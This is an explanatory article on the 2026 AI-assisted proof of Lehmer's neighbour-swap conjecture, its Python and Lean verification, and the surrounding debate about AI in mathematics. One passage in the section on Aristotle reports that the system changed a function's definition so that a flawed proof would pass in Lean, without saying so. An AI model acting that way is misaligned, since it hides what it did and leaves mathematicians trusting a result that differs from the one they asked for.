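We now give every hypercube a back-and-forth cycle in the direction of its rungs. At most one descent or root stitch meets each hypercube, and if one does, we choose a cycle that also contains the edge this stitch uses. The cycles therefore contain all the edges used for gluing, no two gluings use the same edge, and the stitches form a tree. Gluing the cycles together gives a Hamiltonian cycle of the non-stutter graph, and attaching the stutters as spurs gives the walk that Lehmer wanted.

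Four of the 14 gluings for the six dancers involve the cube 02|01|12. Three rung stitches use the rungs with 0201, 0210 and 2010 in front, and a descent stitch uses the edge 020121–200121. The back-and-forth cycle given earlier for this cube contains all four edges. Removing them cuts that cycle into pieces of one, three, two and two arrangements, so the finished cycle passes through the cube four separate times.

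The proof needs no computer check because neither of its inductions starts from a case that requires a search. One starts from a square, whose cycle contains all its edges, and the other from a single domino, which forms only one hypercube. Unlike the long proof, it also does not require shorter rows to have Hamiltonian cycles with particular edges. It builds the cycle for each signature directly from that signature's hypercubes, and explicit rules can determine every choice.

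## How the proof was checked by computer

Verhoeff published two computer checks with the written proof. The Python package nswap builds the cycles for particular signatures and compares each one with the graph. The Lean version checks the argument itself, so it covers every signature.

### Building the cycles and testing them

To build a cycle, nswap follows the rules in the proof. When every colour count is even, for example, it divides the non-stutters into hypercubes, chooses the stitches and glues the cycles together. It never searches for a cycle by trial and error. Such a search might succeed even if one of the rules were wrong, so it would be poor evidence for the proof.

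The test computes the non-stutter graph separately, from its definition. A cycle passes if it visits every point of this graph exactly once and follows one of its lines at every step.

In the main run, nswap built cycles for 210 signatures with 531,918 non-stutters in all, and every cycle passed. The largest graph, for (4,2,2,2), has 18,840 points, because 60 of the 18,900 arrangements are stutters. The program also correctly rejected 81 signatures that have no cycle, and the whole run took 4.1 seconds.

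The 210 signatures include repeats, mostly with the colours in a different order, such as (4,3,2) and (2,3,4). If we ignore the order, 115 remain. The repeats are still useful tests because the proof treats the two lowest-numbered colours differently from the others, so renaming the colours can produce a different cycle.

Other tests check individual steps of the proof. One confirms, for rows of up to ten objects, that the links between hypercubes form a tree and never share an arrangement. Another runs Stachowiak's 1992 construction on 289 signatures with almost 1.6 million arrangements.

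Tests like these are good at catching a wrong rule or a forgotten case. For example, the article mistakenly says that rung stitches alone are enough for two colours. A program that followed this rule would leave the square 01|01|00 of (4,2) unconnected, and its cycle would contain only 8 of the 12 non-stutters. Since nswap passed the test for (4,2), it must also use the descent stitch, so the mistake is only in the article's explanation.

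The longest rows in the main run have 16 objects, but there are infinitely many signatures. Opperman's *Permutation generation by neighbor-swaps*, which describes the program from the 2024 thesis, announces a proof of Lehmer's conjecture and a set of automated tests, although the proof had a gap.

### Three layers of Lean

The Lean version, with about 37,700 lines, has three layers:

| Layer | Lines, rounded | What it proves | What it takes as given |
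|---|---:|---|---|
| Hypercube package | 10,800 | Cycles when at most one count is odd | Cycles for signatures with exactly two odd counts |
| Stachowiak package | 8,300 | Cycles when two or more counts are odd | A path for two colours with odd counts |
| Connecting part | 18,700 | The missing path, the links between the packages and the final theorem | No further results about these graphs |

The hypercube package proves Lean theorems of the form "if A, then B", where A is a result that someone else will prove later. For example, it shows that the non-stutter graph of (4,3,2) has a Hamiltonian cycle if the graphs of (3,3,2) and (4,3,1) have one. These are the signatures of the first eight objects when the last object has one of the two colours with an even count. Unlike a "sorry", the condition is part of the theorem, so nobody can use the conclusion without first proving it.

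The connecting part first uses Verhoeff's 2017 construction to prove that the path for two colours with odd counts exists. Eades, Hickey and Read found this path in 1984. Its existence satisfies the condition in the Stachowiak package, whose theorem then satisfies the condition in the hypercube package.

The packages may also represent the same object in different ways. One might store a row of objects as a list, and another as a rule that assigns a colour to each place. A person would treat these as the same thing, but Lean requires a proof that they correspond. The connecting part proves this for the arrangements, stutters, edges and cycles, so combining the packages requires no unproved assumptions.

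### Why the 1992 paper needed checking too

The new proof relies heavily on Stachowiak's theorem. In the main Python run, 104 of the 210 signatures have two or more odd counts, so their cycles come directly from Stachowiak's construction. Another 40 have one odd count, and most of these need the construction for some of their groups. The other 66 have only even counts and don't need it. A mistake in Stachowiak's 1992 paper could therefore have invalidated most of the result, even if the new part had been fully checked in Lean.

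The Lean version follows the paper through all 12 lemmas. It would have been quicker to add Stachowiak's theorem as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean package *p-neq-np-lean*, about whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, takes this approach. Its description lists no "sorry" but two axioms, both of which are results with published proofs. Lean therefore checks that the package's conclusion follows from these two results, but not that the results are true.

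Lean can print every axiom behind a theorem. For Verhoeff's main theorem, the list contains only three, all standard in Lean:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so one can replace the other.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an object from any collection that isn't empty, even without a rule for picking it.
- `Quot.sound`: if we sort objects into classes, two objects that count as equivalent belong to the same class.

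If any step of the proof contained a "sorry", the list would include a fourth axiom, `sorryAx`. The list would also include an extra axiom if Lean had relied on a separately compiled program, a common shortcut for long calculations, to check the two explicit cycles, of 28 and 84 arrangements, that the proof uses when one colour count is odd. Neither axiom appears, so the proof depends only on Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks every step.

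### What people still have to read

The final theorem, `reformulatedLehmer_of_cube`, states Verhoeff's reformulated conjecture that the non-stutter graph has a Hamiltonian cycle unless it belongs to one of the two exceptional families. People still have to read this statement and the definitions it uses.

If the file excluded every signature with an odd count, instead of only the two exceptional families, Lean would still accept the theorem, but the theorem would cover only signatures whose counts are all even.

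Such differences are common. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many results in OpenAI's October release of mathematical results have informal and formal versions that differ in subtle or significant ways. In *AIProver* (2026), Ganesh tested how well AI systems translate theorems and proofs into Lean, using 771 examples with no public Lean version. Within four attempts, Ganesh's own model correctly translated the meaning of 36.7% of them, and Aristotle did worse. The coding agent Claude Code reached 79.8% with Ganesh's method added.

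Verhoeff's Lean files contain some evidence that the definitions are right. For example, the connecting part proves that even arrangements outnumber odd ones by exactly the number of stutters, which would almost certainly be false if the definition of a stutter were wrong. Each package also has a *blueprint*, a guide that links every mathematical statement to its Lean counterpart and records whether the proof is finished.

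Lehmer's original conjecture follows from the reformulated one once we attach the stutters as spurs and supply paths for the exceptional families. The argument for attaching the stutters is proved separately in the connecting part. Verhoeff does not name any one Lean theorem that states all of Lehmer's conjecture.

### How Aristotle writes a Lean proof

Harmonic's Aristotle, which wrote the first two packages, combines a language model with Lean. According to *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), the model first writes a proof in ordinary language and breaks it into short lemmas. It then translates the lemmas' statements into Lean and corrects them when Lean reports an error.

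Next, a search tries to prove each lemma. The model generates a piece of Lean code, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. The code can split a problem into several cases, all of which must be proved, so the search tries the case that looks hardest first. It also tries to disprove statements, which helps it abandon false lemmas early. If the main theorem is still unproved after the search, the model keeps the lemmas that were proved, revises the others and starts again.

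With this method, Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It has since become an agent that can also edit files in an existing Lean project, according to Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct*. Verhoeff does not say what instructions Aristotle received for Lehmer's conjecture.

Aristotle doesn't always follow the proof it is given. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case where ChatGPT wrote a proof with a gap. The mathematicians noticed the gap only after Aristotle had finished the Lean version, and were puzzled that Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean version back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had changed the definition of a function to make the argument work.

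A finished Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that every sentence of the written proof is correct. The remark about rung stitches in Verhoeff's article is an example. The blueprint for the hypercube package follows the article's order, which makes the two versions easier to compare.

### A thousand lines for one page

Stachowiak's paper is eight pages long, and its Lean version has 8,300 lines. Much of the Lean version spells out details that a reader of the paper fills in without noticing.

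On paper, gluing two cycles takes one sentence: remove two parallel edges and join the cycles with the edges that connect their ends. If a Lean file stores each cycle as a list, the edge to remove may run from the last entry back to the first, or the second cycle may run in the wrong direction. The proof then has to rotate or reverse a list and show that the result is still the same cycle. It also has to show that the combined list contains every arrangement once. Renaming the colours takes similar work, because the proof must show that renaming preserves swaps and stutters.

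Some of the length also comes from building concepts that are not yet in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean. Ganesh points out that research proofs often need such concepts. Aristotle's style may also add length. Sharpe (2026), in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, found it faster than a person at filling gaps in simple tasks, but thought its proofs could be shorter.

Verhoeff's Lean version is slightly longer than that of a "massive group project" described by theHigherGeometer (2026), which has 35,600 lines of Lean, most of them written by people. Verhoeff completed the accompanying article less than a month after starting with Opus 5.5. Asher (2026) writes in *Formalize everything, now!* that as recently as November 2024, people took several years to put a single serious theorem into Lean.

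### Plans for Mathlib

Verhoeff plans to offer parts of the work to Mathlib, where others could use them in their own proofs. The candidates are the hypercube package, the Stachowiak package and the part that connects them. The general results about gluing cycles and finding routes through hypercubes seem the most useful, since they apply well beyond coloured rows.

The code first has to move to a newer version of Lean, and this work is in progress. It uses version 4.28.0 and the same copy of Mathlib as the Erdős proof from March 2026, so it was at least half a year behind by the time the article was finished. Lean and Mathlib change often, and a proof written for one version may fail in the next. The names and documentation also need work.

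Mathlib's reviewers may not want the code. Harmonic says that leaders of large Lean projects increasingly accept Aristotle's contributions without changes. But Avigad and colleagues, who are experienced Lean users, describe a project on packing spheres in eight dimensions where cleaning up AI-written code was more trouble than starting again. They also doubt that anyone will have much use for Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

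Some argue that when a theorem is already beyond doubt, a Lean proof is valuable only if people can build on it. That applies to Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been settled for decades, but not to Lehmer's conjecture, which had no published proof. The Lean version of Verhoeff's proof was therefore worth having even if none of it ends up in Mathlib.

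## October to December 2026: the announcement and what it was taken to show

Verhoeff dated his article 30 September 2026 and posted it online as a preprint. TU/e announced the proof on 8 October, judging by the date in Baijens's link to the university's news item, and IO+ published its article the next day. According to Verhoeff's reference list, Lehmer's question was still rated as an unsolved research problem in the eighth digital release of Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* in July.

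The press covered AI at least as much as the theorem. Baijens's headline is about AI growing from assistant to grandmaster, and the English version at IO+ uses "servant" instead of "assistant".

### Two days after OpenAI's papers

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers produced by an internal model. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow puts the number at 712 in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts it at 722. It also reports that the results form 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Lehmer's conjecture is not among the results.

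IO+ writes that OpenAI released its proofs "without warning", whereas Verhoeff worked closely with AI models on a single problem. That description of Verhoeff's work fits the long proof better than the one he published, which Opus 5.5 found on its own. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results.

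Verhoeff told IO+ that OpenAI's list contained almost nothing he recognised as a mathematician, let alone anything a wider audience could understand, and he called it "truly esoteric". He wondered how such a large number of results advances mathematics. He had also heard that the papers were not very accessible, though he did not claim to have read them.

"Esoteric" may be fair for most of the list, but some of its problems are famous and easy to state. Gasarch (2026) discusses several in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. One, which a layperson can understand at least as easily as Lehmer's conjecture, is how many colours it takes to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between four and seven. Aubrey de Grey ruled out four in 2018,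 and OpenAI's model has now ruled out five.

The complaint about the writing has more support. Gasarch found that one paper misquotes the earlier result it improves, and OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

Fortnow replies that people's first proofs are often messy too. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, which Fortnow could not give. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He hopes that people, with or without AI, will find simpler versions of OpenAI's most important results.

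Lehmer's conjecture went through the same process unusually fast. The first proof was long and hard to survey, and a much simpler one replaced it within weeks, before anyone outside the project had to read the first. This supports Fortnow's hope that a messy proof need not be final. His comparison doesn't fully answer Verhoeff, though, because Håstad's manuscript was a single paper. If each of 712 papers needs a reader with many hours to spare, most may wait a long time for one.

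### One problem and two attempts

Verhoeff concludes from his experience that the mathematical abilities of AI models are advancing "at a remarkable pace". His main evidence is that a model made no progress on Lehmer's problem in March, but Opus 5.5 solved it in September.

This test has several strengths. The problem was the same both times, so the later model did not get an easier one. The same expert was involved both times and could tell whether an answer was useful. No complete proof had appeared in print, so Opus 5.5 could not have copied one from the published literature. Lean has checked the result, so judging success does not depend on anyone's impression of how "mature" a model seems.

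But other things besides the model had changed by September. Verhoeff knew the problem better, and the brief was different. Several agents also worked together, and they may have helped with the core ideas too, since his acknowledgements say that Opus 5.5 "found and developed" the proof in a multi-agent effort. He does not say how long the March attempt lasted or whether it used more than one agent.

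Luck could also have played a part, since a model can fail at a problem once and solve it the next time. Suppose the two models were equally good, each with the same chance p of finding a proof in one attempt. The probability of a failure followed by a success would be

p × (1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half, and is then 1/4. Two attempts therefore count against the idea that nothing improved, but only moderately. The months in between add something, because five other models worked on the problem without finding the short proof. They were mostly helping with a different approach, however, so they may never have had a fair chance to find it.

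A better test would be to give the March model the September brief and Opus 5.5 the March request, several times each and without internet access, because the proof is now online. If the March model still failed with the September brief, the improvement would be due to the newer model, but if it succeeded, much of the improvement would be due to the brief.

There is also a selection effect. Other mathematicians may have given Opus 5.5 their favourite problems without success, but a university is unlikely to announce that. OpenAI's release is more informative because it includes a total. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one problem, which is only a guess, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received.

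Verhoeff is right that the models improved quickly, and by October OpenAI's results were much stronger evidence for this than any single problem could be. His own experience is less useful for judging when they improved and how fast. He told IO+ that the most advanced models could not yet do serious mathematics in December 2025 but could by May. A problem of Knuth's suggests that the change came earlier.

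### "Claude's Cycles"

The problem came up while Knuth was writing about Hamiltonian cycles for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a network whose points are labelled with three digits, each from 0 to m − 1, where m is a whole number greater than 2. Three one-way arrows leave every point, each raising a different digit by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. For m = 3, there are 27 points, and the arrows from 021 lead to 121, 001 and 022. The task is to divide all the arrows into three Hamiltonian cycles.

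Knuth had a solution for m = 3 and asked for a general one. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, which made it likely that solutions always exist. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's exact words and told the model to write down what it had learned after every program it ran.

Opus 4.6 made 31 attempts in about an hour. It first tried simple formulas and then a brute-force search, which was too slow. In the fifteenth attempt, it grouped the points by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arrow raises one digit by 1, so it leads from one group to the next.

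With this grouping, the model could find solutions for small m by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer changes for the worse as it goes on. But these solutions did not reveal a general rule, and after exploration 25 the model wrote that it needed "pure math". In exploration 30, it went back to a solution that the random search had found in exploration 20 and found that the choice of arrow in each group depended on only one digit. The next program turned this into a rule that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the rule for every odd m up to 101, and it worked each time.

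For one of the three cycles, the rule is:

- If s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m − 1, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

For m = 3, this gives a cycle through all 27 points. It starts at 022, goes through the rows of the table from top to bottom, and returns from 222 to 022.

| First digit | Last two digits, in the order of the walk |
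|---:|---|
| 0 | 22, 02, 00, 01, 11, 12, 10, 20, 21 |
| 1 | 21, 01, 11, 12, 22, 02, 00, 10, 20 |
| 2 | 20, 21, 01, 02, 00, 10, 11, 12, 22 |

### What was left for Knuth to prove

Opus 4.6 had found a rule and tested it, but had not proved that it works for every odd m. Knuth wrote that proof. He begins by noting that all the points with the same first digit come one after another, as the table shows, because the rule raises i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. So it is enough to show that the walk visits all m² points with a given first digit before moving on.

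In the example, the points that begin with 0 and have s = 0 are visited in the order 000, 012, 021, so the last digit goes 0, 2, 1. It rises by 2 each time, wrapping around to 0 after m − 1. If m is odd, steps of two reach every digit before they repeat, and the walk visits all the points in the group. If m is even, they reach only half the digits. For m = 4, the walk leaves the points that begin with 0 after visiting only eight of the 16. Knuth treats the other first digits, and then the other two cycles, in a similar way.

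He also showed that the model's solution is one of exactly 760 of the same general type that work for every odd m. He looked at several others and thought none of them was nicer, although a correspondent later pointed out a simpler one among the 760.

Stappers had to restart the session after random errors, which lost some earlier results, and he repeatedly had to remind the model to record its progress. When he asked it to continue with even m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly.

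On 2 March, Stappers spent about four more hours on the even case but still didn't find a full solution. Two days later, Ho Boon Suan in Singapore sent Knuth a program, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex, for even m from 8 upwards. Ho had tested it on every even m up to 200 and on some larger values up to 2,000, where the network has eight billion points. He then asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, to prove that the program always works. It produced a 14-page paper, which Ho told Knuth needed no editing. Since Stappers already had solutions for 4 and 6, this settled every even case except m = 2, which mathematicians had long known to be impossible.

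Keston Aquino-Michaels soon found a much simpler construction for even m, using a GPT model and a Claude model that shared their data. Kim Morrison had meanwhile formalized Knuth's proof for odd m in Lean.

### How the two cases compare

In both cases, the model made progress by grouping the points of a network, using digit sums for Knuth's problem and the contents of dominoes for Lehmer's. The main difference is that Opus 4.6 produced a rule that a person had to prove, while Opus 5.5 also produced the proof.

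This is not a reliable measure of six months' progress, because GPT-5.4 Pro was already writing a complete proof in early March. Its task was narrower, though, since it started from a program that already seemed to work and only had to show why. In the even case, Opus 4.6 failed and GPT-5.3-codex found a construction within the same week, so one model's failure in March does not establish what others could do at the time.

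Lehmer's problem was also harder than Knuth's. Few people can have tried Knuth's, which was new, while Verhoeff, Opperman and others had made serious attempts at Lehmer's. A model that could solve Knuth's might well fail at Lehmer's, so Opus 4.6's success in February is compatible with the unsuccessful attempt in March. Together with the proof in September, these results suggest that the models first managed fairly new problems and later some that had resisted experts for decades, but two problems are too few to establish a general pattern.

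### The Dutch debate on teaching and research

Verhoeff told IO+ that AI is changing mathematics far more deeply than the calculator did in the 1970s or computer algebra in the 1980s. He thinks TU/e and other universities have to reconsider how they teach mathematics and do research. The article does not report any specific changes he would make.

His Eindhoven colleague Jim Portegies warned, in Vels's *AI in math* (June 2026), that an AI-generated proof can look flawless and still be wrong. Lean deals with much of that problem, and did so for Lehmer's conjecture. In Vox magazine's *Wiskunde op zijn kop door AI* (November 2026), Portegies raised a concern that Lean does not address. He sees a fair amount of evidence that people learn better without AI. He imagined a mathematics institute that would train students without it, and expects that its graduates would be in great demand in both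 mathematics and business. He also wants the field to keep a place for mathematicians who prefer not to use AI, for example because of the energy that data centres consume.

Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister, asks in the same article how students who can use a group of AI agents will learn to understand what the agents are doing and judge their answers. Verhoeff could supervise Opus 5.5 because he had studied Lehmer's problem for decades, mostly before AI could help. Someone who starts with the agents will need another way to develop that judgement.

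In an interview reported in NPO Radio 1's *Robbert Dijkgraaf over wiskundige AI-doorbraak*, Dijkgraaf called AI a very bad colleague because it absorbs everyone's work, comes up with a solution and credits nobody. Verhoeff's article, by contrast, traces most parts of the proof to the people who first had the ideas. Dijkgraaf also worries that one or two companies will keep their best models to themselves. That concern applies more to OpenAI's release than to Lehmer's conjecture, which was proved with the help of a publicly available model.

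He compared receiving a finished solution to being told the last line of a thriller without reading the book. For students, the loss is also practical. Lehmer's problem gave at least four of them in Eindhoven a thesis or project, and they could make progress without solving all of it. A supervisor offering a similar problem now has to consider that a model might solve it in an afternoon. Portegies's institute would avoid this by keeping AI out. Other universities could let students use AI and assess how well they explain, check and simplify its output.
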